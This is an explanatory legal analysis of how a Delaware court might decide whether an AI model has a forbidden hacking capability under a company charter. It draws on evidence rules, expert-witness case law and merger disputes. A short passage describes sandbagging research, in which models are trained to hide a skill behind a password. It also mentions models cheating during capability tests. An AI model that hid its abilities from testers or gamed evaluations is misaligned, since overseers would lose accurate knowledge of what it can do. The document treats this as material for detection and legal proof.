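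An admission of this sort doesn't bind the company, which may explain or contradict it at trial. A fact that the company concedes in its formal court filings ordinarily does bind it. How much an admission proves depends on its wording. A company can say it "cannot rule out" a capability that its model has a one in ten chance of possessing, so the phrase falls well short of "more likely than not". OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" the model as High capability. That describes how OpenAI would handle the model, and is only weak evidence of what the model can do.

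The statement "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold is much stronger evidence, because the company has investigated the question and stated its answer. A company that had written this would have to argue that its framework and its charter set different tests. OpenAI's framework covers exploits developed "without human intervention", but the September announcement paraphrased this as working "without a person guiding each step", given "the right tools and access". The invented charter says "without human assistance", so the company could argue that supplying the tools was assistance. It could also argue that taking over one computer through its browser is not the same as breaking into a network. Either argument might succeed, but a judge would probably ask why a model that can take over a computer could not break into a network.

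The company would also argue that treating safety labels as admissions would discourage caution. Evidence law recognises a similar concern in Rule 407, which bars a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because allowing it might discourage repairs. The rule probably doesn't help the company, since the company usually labels a model before any accident, and the stockholder would be trying to prove a capability, not a fault. But the concern is a sound reason to give little weight to "cannot rule out". The tests and messages behind the label would be better evidence for either side than the label itself.

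### One test and three ways to write the trigger

A simplified example shows how much the wording of the trigger matters. Suppose the experts agree that, before any testing, the new model has a 30% chance of being able to break into a defended network. Their test flags 80% of models that have this capability and 20% of models that lack it.

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not. The test would flag 240 of the 300 and 140 of the 700. If the disputed model is flagged, the chance that it has the capability is therefore

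(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%.

Of the 620 models that the test would not flag, 60 would still have the capability, so a model that tests negative has about a 10% chance of having it.

| The charter bans training a model that... | Positive result (63%) | Negative result (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| "has" the capability | Met | Not met |
| "is reasonably likely to have" it | Met | Probably not met |
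| "cannot be shown to lack" it | Met | Depends on what "shown" means |

If the trigger uses the word "has", the stockholder wins with a positive result, because the chance that the model has the capability is 63%, which is more than half. The judge would then treat the capability as an established fact, despite the 37% chance that the model lacks it. If the company persuaded the judge to require clear and convincing evidence, 63% would not be enough.

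If the charter says "is reasonably likely to have", the stockholder has to prove only the likelihood. The phrase has no fixed numerical meaning. In its rules on company disclosures, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has described it as a lower standard than "more likely than not", so a model with a 40% chance of having the capability might qualify. A 10% chance probably would not, although the stockholder would argue that it is a reasonable level at which to worry about a dangerous weapon.

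The wording "cannot be shown to lack" reverses the burden, because the ban applies unless someone proves that the model lacks the capability. Nobody can prove that after a positive test result. After a negative one, the company can say that the model is 90% likely to lack the capability, which is more than enough if "shown" has its ordinary civil meaning of "shown to be more likely than not". The stockholder would reply that the founders chose such cautious words because they wanted something close to certainty. A judge could accept either reading, so founders who choose this wording should also state how sure the company must be.

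The starting figure of 30% matters as much as the test. Had the experts begun at 10%, a positive result would have raised the chance only to 31%, and the stockholder would have lost under the wording "has". A positive result on this test raises the chance above one half only if the starting figure is above 20%. A second positive result would raise 63% to 87%, but only if the two tests err independently, which is unlikely if the same people ran both with the same software.

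Real tests of AI models don't have known error rates, because measuring them would require many models whose true abilities were already known. Judges also don't usually assign probabilities to facts. But the calculation shows what the experts should argue about, especially how often the test flags harmless models and how likely the dangerous capability seemed before the test.

### What the stockholder can demand from the company

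The stockholder has the burden of proof, but the company holds nearly all the evidence. Before suing, he can ask to inspect the company's books and records under section 220 of the General Corporation Law. Since the law was amended in 2025, that right has ordinarily covered formal materials such as board minutes and presentations. He might learn from these that the directors received a warning about hacking tests, but he would not usually get the test logs.

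Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, goes much further, though it must be proportionate and not too costly. The stockholder can make the company name someone to testify on its behalf about how it tested the model. The stockholder would also ask for access to the model under Court of Chancery Rule 34, which covers requests to inspect, test or sample.

The company would respond by requesting a protective order under Rule 26(c), which lets the judge restrict who sees sensitive material. Some restriction would be easy to justify because the logs might contain working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI, for example, was still reporting Astra's two newly found flaws to V8's maintainers when it published its results. Judges commonly limit the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts, which would be especially important if the stockholder, like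 Musk, also owned a competitor.

Access to the model is harder to arrange. The company would not hand over a copy, and the stockholder would not accept a demonstration controlled by the company. In software disputes, the opposing expert often reads the source code on an isolated computer provided by the code's owner, and a similar arrangement could work here. The expert would run tests on the company's secured machines, with an agreed budget and enough containment to stop the model from attacking anyone outside.

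The expert would need to test the right version of the model. OpenAI noted that its published results for Astra reflected the access it gives approved security users, not the ordinary product, so tests of the ordinary product could understate what the model can do. The expert would also need privacy, because the company could otherwise read his prompts as he typed them and prepare its answer before he had written his report. He might also want to train the model briefly on hacking exercises to bring out hidden skills. That would arguably be the "further training" that his own client says the charter forbids, so the parties should ask the judge to approve it in advance.

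An expert working under a court order would have an advantage over outside evaluators invited by developers, because the company could not veto the expert's conclusions, though it could ask the judge to keep parts of the report confidential.

### Lost and withheld evidence

Developers overwrite old versions of models and delete logs, and their staff use messaging services that erase conversations automatically. Once the company should reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to stop this. Court of Chancery Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic information that a party should have kept and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure that harm, such as letting the stockholder present evidence about the loss. If the company acted recklessly or meant to deprive the stockholder of the evidence, the judge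 may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the company, or even enter judgment against it. The federal version of the rule allows these harsher measures only when the party acted with intent.

Vice Chancellor Laster used that power in *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), after a hedge fund and its founder recklessly failed to keep text messages. He presumed facts against them and raised their standard of proof to clear and convincing evidence. If an AI company had recklessly deleted the logs of its hacking tests, a judge could presume that the logs recorded successful break-ins and leave the company to prove otherwise. If the remaining evidence were evenly balanced, the stockholder would win because of that presumption.

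If a company still has the evidence but disobeys an order to produce logs or give the expert access, Rule 37(b) allows the judge to treat the disputed facts as established or bar the company from presenting its own evidence on them. Judges often choose a milder response. In *Foley v. Session Corp.* (2025), the court awarded the plaintiffs their expenses from a discovery dispute, including attorneys' fees.

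Even if the company has broken no rule, a judge may draw conclusions from the evidence it leaves out. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the principle that when a party offers weak evidence despite having stronger evidence, a court may infer that the stronger evidence would have hurt it. A company would risk that inference if it called its head of policy to testify about the hacking tests but didn't call the engineers who ran them.

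None of this lets the judge penalise a company for deleting data before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. Whether someone can sue only to preserve data is contested. In 2025 asbestos manufacturers asked the Court of Chancery to stop firms that process injury claims from destroying old claims data on a schedule, according to an opinion the Delaware Courts published. The judge in that case, without being asked, turned to a centuries-old procedure called the equitable bill of discovery, and the Delaware Supreme Court accepted an appeal on whether that was an error. A stockholder who suspected a problem would do better to send the company a written demand to keep the model and its logs, because the company could then hardly claim that it had not expected a lawsuit.

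Rule 37(e) also applies only to information that once existed. If the company never tested whether its model could break into a network, the court would have no lost logs on which to base a presumption, and the stockholder's own expert would have to run the test.

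## How does a judge choose between opposing expert witnesses?

A Chancery judge would almost certainly let both sides' experts testify, then decide whose reasoning fits the evidence better. Delaware judges can exclude an unreliable expert, and in 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court told them to use that power more firmly, but it matters most where an expert might mislead a jury. The Court of Chancery's longest experience with rival experts comes from disputes over the value of shares. In those cases, the Supreme Court pushed judges to rely more on prices set by investors than on either side's expert, but AI capability has no such price.

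### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of Delaware's rules of evidence lets a qualified expert give an opinion that will help whoever decides the facts. The opinion must rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case. Delaware judges read the rule alongside *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court suggested five questions to ask about a method, none of them decisive on its own: whether it has been tested, how often it errs, whether other specialists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it.

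Of the factors a judge uses to assess expert evidence, AI capability evaluations do best on whether the method can be tested. If an expert says a model broke into a practice network in three of ten attempts, the other side's expert can repeat the test, provided the company supplies the same saved version of the model, the same software and the same budget.

Error rates are the weak point because nobody knows the true abilities of most models, so nobody can count how often a test gets them wrong. Research on sandbagging offers a partial remedy. Researchers train models to hide a skill behind a password, then count how often a testing method fails to find it. An expert could run her method on such models before trial and report how many skills it missed. That figure might not hold for skills that are hard to find for other reasons, but most experts will have no measured error rate at all.

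Peer review is scarce too. Developers and testers mostly publish results on their own websites, and the models change faster than journals can review them. Independent reanalysis can partly substitute for peer review, as when Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data and found some of its intervals too narrow. But testers keep their questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, which makes outside checking harder. In a lawsuit, the judge can solve that problem by letting the opposing expert see the questions under a protective order.

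Evaluators share few standards on how many attempts to allow a model or how to count a run in which it cheated. An expert can therefore choose the rules that suit her client, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice can matter. A judge should ask whether the expert fixed her rules before she saw the results.

Whether a method is accepted depends on what it is used for. AI researchers widely use METR's time horizons to track progress between models, but that doesn't make time horizons a good test of hacking ability. In *Bowen v. DuPont* (2006), an expert used an established formula for how much of a chemical passes through skin. The Delaware Supreme Court asked whether the formula was reliable as used in that case, and faulted the expert for relying on it alone. An expert who inferred hacking ability from a model's programming horizon and ignored the model's results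 on simulated networks would invite the same criticism.

### What the Zantac ruling changed

Nearly 75,000 people sued in Delaware's Superior Court, which holds jury trials, claiming that the heartburn drug Zantac had given them cancer. They argued that its active ingredient, ranitidine, breaks down into NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The manufacturers asked the trial judge to exclude the plaintiffs' experts, but she refused, citing a "liberal thrust" in favour of admitting expert testimony, and left most of their criticisms for the jury.

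The Delaware Supreme Court reversed her on July 10, 2025, in *In re Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation*. Under the ruling, the party offering an expert must prove that the opinion more likely than not meets each requirement of Rule 702, with no presumption in its favour. The trial judge must resolve objections to an expert's data and methods, and cannot leave them to the jury as questions of "weight". The justices presented this as existing law, consistent with the federal rule, but in practice it ends the habit of admitting doubtful experts because a case is close.

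In a dispute over a capability trigger, the stockholder would have to prove the capability, but each side would have to show that its own expert's methods were reliable.

The plaintiffs' experts also relied on studies of people who took in NDMA from food or from fumes in rubber factories. Both sources contain other carcinogens, and the experts had not reliably shown that the doses were comparable to those from Zantac. Experts may use studies of exposure from other sources if they can connect the findings to the product. In an earlier case about brake pads, experts could use research on raw chrysotile asbestos because they had compared the size and shape of the fibres and shown that the two forms were equally carcinogenic.

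AI experts will nearly always extrapolate from indirect evidence, such as results from an earlier model, a replica network or a benchmark. Suppose the stockholder's expert argues that an older model took over AISI's practice network and the new model is stronger overall, so the new one can do it too. Her argument has a gap like the one in *Zantac*. She could close much of it by running both models on the same hacking tasks and showing that the new one does at least as well on the steps where the older one struggled.

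The opinion also describes how the scare over Zantac began, a warning that a test can create what it is meant to detect. Valisure, an online pharmacy, reported more than three million nanograms of NDMA per tablet, against a daily limit of 96 that regulators had set for other drugs. It had heated the drug to 266 degrees Fahrenheit, and it found none at body temperature. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that Valisure's equipment had produced the NDMA. The software around an AI model can distort a test in a similar way. If the testers load that software with a ready-made attack, a successful break-in may mainly show the testers' abilities, and an expert should be able to say what happened when she removed the attack.

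One of the plaintiffs' experts relied on results that were not statistically significant, although he required significance in his own professional work. The Delaware Supreme Court said that an expert can sometimes rely on such results but must explain why. A stockholder's expert who cited the biology trial's 85.5% probability that AI helped novices would have to defend an analysis that the researchers designed after the trial ended.

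### Why a Chancery judge rarely excludes an expert

Garcia and Tanner (2026), in *‘Setting the Standard’*, expect *Zantac* to have little effect in the Court of Chancery. Its judges often deny motions to exclude experts, reasoning that they can weigh the testimony after trial. In *Beard Research v. Kates* (2009), the judge called the gatekeeping duty "critical in a jury trial" but less pressing when there is no jury. He admitted the disputed testimony because he could judge its worth after hearing the cross-examination. When Garcia and Tanner wrote in July 2026, no Chancery opinion had cited *Zantac*.

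The practice of admitting doubtful expert reports makes sense when a judge decides the case without a jury. Excluding a report keeps a jury from seeing it, but a judge has to study the report before she can exclude it. She can ignore an admitted report that she finds worthless, but if she excludes it and the Delaware Supreme Court disagrees, she may have to hold a second trial.

A judge may therefore admit an expert's testimony without believing it. In the litigation over Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity, one of the plaintiffs' experts testified that SolarCity had been insolvent, and in 2022 the judge found that testimony not credible. Another Chancery judge did much the same with a valuation expert in a dispute over the software firm ThoughtWorks.

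When Chancery judges do exclude expert testimony, it is often for reasons other than bad science. Garcia and Tanner cite a 2022 ruling against an expert who presented some legal conclusions as testimony, and a 2023 order about an expert whom a party had disclosed too late. Experts in a charter case would also risk offering legal conclusions. An AI expert can describe what the model did and how much the testers helped it, but the judge decides whether that help was "human assistance" under the clause. The judge may also bar experts from discussing subjects that the case doesn't raise, as happened to Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman*.

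The losing side can still cite *Zantac* on appeal, because Rule 702 applies in the Court of Chancery too. A judge who relied on an expert without explaining why the method was sound would risk reversal. The *Daubert* questions are likely to come up either way, but a Chancery judge may answer them only in the opinion after trial.

### What the court learned from valuing shares

In many mergers, a stockholder who thinks the price is too low can refuse it and ask the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of the shares. In this procedure, called appraisal, each side hires an expert, who usually forecasts the company's future cash flows and calculates what they are worth today. Small changes in the assumed growth rate can greatly change the result.

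Three of these cases reached the Delaware Supreme Court between 2017 and 2019. They arose from a private equity firm's 2014 purchase of DFC Global, a payday lender; the 2013 buyout of Dell, the computer maker, by its founder and another private equity firm; and HP's 2015 purchase of Aruba Networks.

| Value per share | DFC Global | Dell | Aruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's expert | $7.94 | $12.68 | $19.75 |
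| Stockholders' expert | $17.90 | $28.61 | $32.57 |
| Price paid in the deal | $9.50 | $13.75 | $24.67 |
| Trial judge's value | $10.30 | $17.62 | $17.13 |
| Result of the appeal | Sent back | Sent back | $19.10 |

In Dell's case, two eminent experts using similar methods reached valuations 126% apart. The trial judge made his own cash-flow calculation and gave no weight to the share price or the deal price, because he thought investors had focused too much on the company's short-term results. The Delaware Supreme Court found no good support for that view. Many well-informed investors traded Dell's shares, and other potential buyers had examined the company and declined to pay more. If Dell had been worth $28.61 a share, the higher expert's figure, a rival could have offered $15 and made a very large profit.

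The DFC judge gave equal weight to a cash-flow value, a comparison with similar companies and the deal price. When the company pointed out an error in his cash-flow model, he corrected it but also raised the long-term growth rate from 3.1% to 4%. The correction alone would have lowered his valuation, but with both changes it rose from $10.21 to $10.30. The justices held that the evidence did not support the higher growth rate and that he had not adequately explained the equal weights. They declined to create a legal presumption in favour of the deal price, but they plainly thought it deserved more weight.

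In Aruba's case the judge adopted the average share price from before news of the deal got out, which was lower than either side's expert had proposed. The Delaware Supreme Court objected, partly because the parties had little chance to address that approach at trial. It awarded the deal price minus the part that reflected HP's expected savings from combining the companies. A judge who devised a new measure of AI capability after the experts had testified could face a similar objection.

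Market prices persuaded the justices because many people had set them with their own money, using good information and without a lawsuit in mind. Nobody trades on whether a particular AI model can break into a defended corporate network. The nearest substitute is a test that an outside body with no stake in a lawsuit ran before the dispute began, such as AISI's work on Mythos Preview. But AISI's result reflects one team's choices and a few practice networks, while a market price combines the judgments of thousands of people who profit by correcting one another.

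Software maintainers provide a narrower check. When a model finds an undisclosed flaw, they can confirm that it is real, and they have no stake in what the charter means. Their confirmation is good evidence that the model can find flaws in that software, but much weaker evidence that it can get past a security team.

The closer precedents are therefore appraisals of private companies, whose shares have no reliable market price. In the 2020 appraisal of SourceHOV, a private document-processing company, the judge found the stockholders' expert more credible than the company's and adopted his valuation almost entirely, arriving at $4,591 a share. In such cases judges closely examine documents that the company produced before anyone thought of suing. The judge in *Gearreald v. Just Care* (2012) rejected management forecasts partly because the managers had prepared them with possible litigation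 in mind. By the same reasoning, hacking tests that engineers ran to decide how to secure a model should count for more than tests they ran after the stockholder complained.

In an appraisal, a judge can choose a value between two experts' figures, but a model either has the forbidden capability or lacks it. The judge can still accept parts of each expert's evidence. She might accept the stockholder's account of what the model did and the company's account of how weak the practice network was, and then decide whether the model probably could have beaten a stronger network. Judges should weigh expert evidence this way in appraisals too. In *Gonsalves v. Straight Arrow Publishers* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a Chancellor who had committed himself in advance to accepting one expert's valuation whole.

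### Help the judge can ask for

Rule 706 allows a judge to appoint an expert. The parties can suggest names, question the expert under oath and still call their own witnesses, and in a civil case they pay the expert. The Delaware Supreme Court recommended this to the Court of Chancery in *In re Shell Oil* (1992), another appraisal in which the experts' valuations were far apart. In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over software in Android phones, a federal judge in San Francisco appointed the economist James Kearl to estimate damages independently because the two companies' figures differed so widely.

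Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about one federal judge in five had ever done so. Many were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of their own cases, and a neutral expert's opinion can easily decide the outcome. Finding someone neutral would be especially hard here. The people who know how to test leading models often depend on developers for access, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or have taken public positions on how dangerous AI is. An appointed expert would be most useful for a narrow task that both sides could watch, such as running an agreed set of attacks on an agreed network.

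The judge could instead appoint a special magistrate, usually an experienced lawyer, to handle part of the case. In 1997 the federal judge hearing the government's case against Microsoft named Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to help decide whether bundling a web browser with Windows broke an earlier settlement. The following year an appeals court cancelled the appointment because the judge had handed over questions central to the parties' rights. In Delaware, under *DiGiacobbe v. Sestak* (1999), a judge must decide afresh any finding by a Chancery magistrate to which a party objects, so giving a magistrate the question of what the model can do would save little time. A magistrate with technical experience could be more useful supervising the experts' access to the model and settling arguments about prompts and budgets on the day they arise.

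Two other methods don't require an outsider. Australian courts often have opposing experts testify together, answering each other directly while the judge asks questions, and English rules allow this too. American judges have been slower to try it, perhaps because the lawyers lose control of the questioning. It would suit a dispute over AI tests, in which the experts may agree on what the logs record but disagree about one or two assumptions. The judge could also ask each expert to recalculate the result using the other's assumptions, which would soon show which assumption caused the difference.

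The judge can also hold a tutorial before trial. In 2018 a federal judge hearing climate suits against oil companies gave both sides a list of questions about climate science and had them present their answers in court. Delaware Supreme Court justices encouraged something close to this in *Zantac*. They acknowledged that "few judges are steeped in scientific knowledge" and said a trial judge may keep questioning experts and lawyers until she feels able to draw conclusions. A tutorial on tokens, harnesses and elicitation would take a day or two, though the judge would have to remember that the lawyers chose the material.

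### Tests that AI systems ran or graded

An expert who tests a leading model will often use other AI systems, which may generate the tasks or read thousands of pages of logs to decide which attempts succeeded, involved cheating or received help. The disputed model's logs record the conduct that the case is about, so they are a different kind of evidence from a grading system's conclusions. Those conclusions resemble an expert opinion, but lawyers cannot cross-examine the system that produced them.

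If a human expert relies on an AI system's conclusions, Rule 702 already requires her to show that doing so was reliable. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to fill the gap left when a party offers those conclusions without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the system. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the 2025 draft, which would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments.

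Many commenters found that phrase too broad. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a redraft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, and would require notice to the other side. The committee did not put the redraft forward in May 2026. The committee above it took no action in June and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

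Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years away at the earliest. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at an October 15 hearing struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by November 3 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI rules.

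A federal rule would not bind the Court of Chancery, and both sides in a dispute over a capability trigger would call experts, so Rule 702 would govern. The redraft's explanatory note is still a good guide for a judge assessing an AI grader. The judge should ask whether anyone has validated the grader in similar circumstances, whether the other side can reproduce its output and examine its records, and whether anyone independent of its developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the grader reaches its results, the note suggests that a party may still be able to rely on studies showing a low error rate. A company that used its own model to grade its own hacking tests would have trouble with the question about independence.

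Even a low error rate can mislead when successes are rare. Suppose an AI grader reads the logs of 1,000 attempts, in 20 of which the model broke in without help. The grader recognises 19 of those, but also flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29 attempts. Only 19 of the 48 flagged attempts, about 40%, are real successes. An expert who reported 48 successes would be giving more than double the true number, even though her grader was right about 97% of the time. She could avoid this mistake by having people read every flagged log, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the grader missed.

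## How has the Court of Chancery handled technically complex disputes?

Chancery judges rarely have scientific training, yet they regularly decide cases about drug data, medical devices and clinical trials. They tend to rely on records that a company's own staff or consultants made before the lawsuit. Those records seem to have mattered most in three of the five post-trial decisions described below. A regulator's position mattered most in another, and the evidence in the fifth was mixed. Expert witnesses helped the judges interpret the evidence but seldom settled a case by themselves. These precedents are an imperfect guide to a capability trigger, because some involved a regulator with settled rules, and AI models have no such regulator.

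### Akorn and its unreliable drug data

Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic injections and eye drops, for $34 a share. The merger agreement let Fresenius withdraw if inaccuracies in Akorn's statements about its regulatory compliance would "reasonably be expected to have a Material Adverse Effect", meaning serious and lasting damage to the business. Later that year, anonymous letters accused Akorn of breaking the rules on testing and data. Fresenius investigated and terminated the deal in April 2018, and Akorn sued to force it to complete the purchase.

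In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), Laster ruled for Fresenius about five months after Akorn sued. The lawyers had eleven weeks to prepare for a five-day trial, in which they submitted 1,892 exhibits and called seven experts to testify in person.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on a manufacturer's own test data when it approves a generic drug, so it requires each company to be able to prove where its data came from and that the data is genuine. Laster had to decide whether Akorn's failures were ordinary lapses or cast doubt on its data as a whole.

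Much of the evidence came from Akorn's own files. In 2016 Akorn hired a consultancy, Cerulean, which found seven critical failings at the company's Illinois plant. Cerulean's consultant testified that some were so basic that he would not expect them "at a company that made Styrofoam cups". Akorn's internal auditors found similar problems at other sites that year and found them again in 2017. In March 2018 they reported that the Illinois plant had completed only 32% of its corrective work and the New Jersey plant none. Laster also concluded that Akorn's senior quality officer had knowingly approved a submission to the FDA that relied on fabricated data.

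The experts disagreed about how unusual Akorn's problems were. David Chesney, who had spent 23 years at the FDA, testified for Fresenius that he had rarely seen such widespread problems. Akorn had hired him in the past to train its staff, which made it harder to dismiss him as partisan. Akorn's expert, Zena Kaufman, had been head of quality at another troubled drug maker. She compared Akorn's problems with the FDA's published criticisms of other companies and concluded that Akorn resembled the rest of the industry.

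Laster thought Kaufman was honest, but he was not persuaded that her method could reliably measure how serious or widespread the problems were. She had never carried out a data audit, and unlike Fresenius's experts, she had not visited Akorn's sites or spoken to its staff. In a charter case, one side's expert might compare the disputed model's published scores with those of other models, while the other side's expert might have read the logs and used the model to attack practice networks. Following *Akorn*'s reasoning, the judge would probably trust the expert who had worked with the model.

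Akorn also pointed to its record of past FDA inspections. Kaufman conceded that significant problems can come to light after a company passes an inspection without a single criticism. After the trial, the FDA issued long lists of deficiencies at both plants and warned that it might withhold approvals from the Illinois one. Laster took this into account, but the internal audits and the experts' site visits had already given him ample evidence.

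### How Laster put a number on the damage

After finding that Akorn's data was unreliable, the court still had to decide whether the damage was large enough to let Fresenius withdraw. Akorn estimated that fixing the problems would cost $44 million. Fresenius estimated $254 million in direct costs, plus up to $1.9 billion in lost value while drugs stayed off the market.

Laster did not believe Akorn's figure. No witness could explain how the company had calculated it, and the employee who read it out in court admitted she had "no idea" whether it was correct. Fresenius's managers had prepared their estimate for their supervisory board and had experience fixing similar problems at a plant in India. But they had assumed that every leading product would need redoing, so Laster treated their figure as the worst case.

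Laster settled on about $900 million, which he described as near the midpoint of the two estimates, though the midpoint is closer to $1.1 billion if Fresenius's two figures are added together. His figure was also close to another expert's calculation that a two-year delay would cost Akorn $808 million. He acknowledged that the estimate was rough and wrote that in an ideal world he would have run computer simulations with different assumptions.

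The loss came to 21% of Akorn's value at the merger price. Neither side had offered evidence on whether a loss of that size was material, so Laster relied mainly on the record and his "own intuition and experience". He then checked his answer against several benchmarks, including the 20% fall in share prices that investors call a bear market and a study which found that buyers who renegotiate after this kind of damage get an average price cut of 15%. He admitted that none of these comparisons was directly on point.

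A judge could face the same gap when deciding whether a network counts as "defended". If the experts argued only about the model, she might have to find her own standard after the trial, perhaps a checklist that insurers use before covering a company against hacking. Each side would do better to offer evidence of what the word means.

### What "would reasonably be expected" means

Laster read "would reasonably be expected" as an objective test that can include harm that has not yet happened, though a mere risk of harm is not enough. He cited a commentator who equates the phrase with "more likely than not". Founders who copied it into a capability trigger might therefore set a higher bar than if they had used "is reasonably likely to have". The phrase would still help a stockholder, because the judge could find from a model's performance in narrower tests that it would be expected to break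 into a defended network, even if no one had watched it do so.

Laster required Fresenius to prove its grounds for withdrawing by a preponderance of the evidence, but he required Akorn, which wanted an order forcing the sale, to prove the facts that would justify one by clear and convincing evidence. This would support a stockholder's argument that the preponderance standard governs whether the model has the capability, even if an order to stop training requires stronger proof.

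Besides the finding about its data, Laster ruled against Akorn because its earnings had collapsed after it signed the agreement and because it had failed to run its business in the ordinary way. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in December 2018 in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018).

### Channel Medsystems and the regulator's answer

A year after *Akorn*, the same court rejected a buyer's attempt to withdraw under similar contract wording. Boston Scientific had agreed to buy Channel Medsystems, which was developing a device to treat heavy menstrual bleeding. In December 2017 Channel discovered that its head of quality had falsified company documents to hide his thefts, including some that had gone to the FDA. Boston Scientific terminated the agreement the following year, and Channel sued.

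Boston Scientific had to show that the fraud would reasonably be expected to cause a material adverse effect, which depended largely on whether the FDA would still trust the evidence that the device worked safely. According to Sherry (2020), in *Court forces merger between Boston Scientific and Channel Medsystems*, Chancellor Andre Bouchard found no material adverse effect because the FDA had accepted Channel's plan to correct the record. The FDA approved the device before the case went to trial.

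Boston Scientific also feared product-liability suits and bad publicity. As Feeley and Cortez (2019) reported in *Boston Scientific Ordered to Complete Channel Medsystems Deal*, Bouchard dismissed those concerns as "based on little more than unsubstantiated speculation". The economists disagreed about the cost of the delay, including whether delays caused by the fraud would reduce Channel's cash flows forever. Compass Lexecon, the consulting firm whose expert testified for Channel, states that Bouchard relied on that testimony. The firm has an interest in advertising its success, but a judge can easily question an assumption that cash flows would fall forever without medical knowledge.

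Bouchard ordered Boston Scientific to complete the purchase. No appellate ruling on the case has come to light.

An AI company that found a dangerous skill in its model and then trained the model to lose it might cite *Channel*, in which the court gave the seller credit for repairing the problem. The comparison would help only partly, because Boston Scientific's agreement concerned the lasting effect on a business, which a repair can limit. A capability trigger applies as soon as the model has the skill, so the retraining would arguably breach it. The company would need charter wording that permits such repairs or a judge willing to read that exception into the charter.

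### Milestones for surgical robots and a drug

The closest commercial equivalent of a trigger is an earnout, in which the buyer of a company promises the former owners more money if the business reaches a stated target. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a developer of surgical robots, paying $3.4 billion upfront and promising up to $2.35 billion more, mostly for obtaining FDA clearances by fixed dates. According to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026), the robots achieved none of the milestones after the FDA changed the clearance it required for some of them. Fortis Advisors, representing the former owners, sued.

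Both sides agreed that the robots had missed the targets. They disputed whether J&J had given the robots the same effort as its own priority devices, as it had promised. Vice Chancellor Lori Will had to understand enough about robot development to tell a technical setback from neglect. J&J's records showed that it had made Auris's main robot compete with another it was already developing, and had then combined the two projects. After a ten-day trial in January 2024, Will found that J&J had broken the merger agreement and committed fraud, according to Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson et al*, an account by the winning side's lawyers.

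In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court, in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), upheld most of her decision. The part it reversed is the most relevant to a capability trigger. One milestone named a specific FDA route, meant for devices that resemble others already on the market. The FDA required a different route, and Will held that J&J had an implied duty to pursue it. The justices disagreed, because the parties had named the route and could have provided for a change. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, read the decision as showing the limits of the implied covenant, the duty of fair dealing that courts use to fill gaps in contracts. The original award had exceeded $1 billion. Selendy Gay (2026), another firm that acted for the former owners, puts the final judgment at approximately $811 million.

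An AI company's charter could run into the same difficulty if it set the threshold as a score on a named hacking test and the test's maintainers later retired it. The stockholder would ask the court to use the successor test, arguing that the founders plainly wanted the ban to keep working. After the J&J decision, a judge would be reluctant to do that unless the charter provided for a replacement. AI tests often become too easy within a year or two, so the founders could have foreseen the problem.

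*Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion* (2024) involved a disputed measurement and a question of effort. Alexion had bought a biotechnology company, Syntimmune, for $400 million and promised up to $800 million more as Syntimmune's experimental antibody advanced. The parties disputed whether the drug's early results met the contract's criteria for the first payment, of $130 million. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn held that they did. Of the five decisions, this one is the closest to a finding that a technology had reached a threshold, although the contract's criteria were far more specific than "break into a defended corporate network".

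To decide whether Alexion had tried hard enough to reach the later milestones, Zurn asked what similar companies would have done with a similar drug. She found that Alexion had abandoned the drug largely for reasons of its own, including the savings expected after AstraZeneca bought Alexion. The J&J contract instead set the standard by the buyer's own usual practice.

Experience with such clauses would help a judge decide how hard testers had tried to bring out a model's ability. If a developer's staff claimed that they had tested the new model properly, the stockholder could ask whether they had tried as hard as they do when preparing a model for sale, as in the J&J case, or whether other skilled testers would have done more, as in Alexion's. Delaware judges have answered both kinds of question about technical work they were not trained to do.

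### A target that nobody found hard to measure

The outcome of *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (2026) depended on the buyer's conduct, although the revenue target was simple to measure. According to Mondaq's summary, Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021. Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million in a set period, up to $250 million. About $80 million above that threshold would earn the sellers the full amount.

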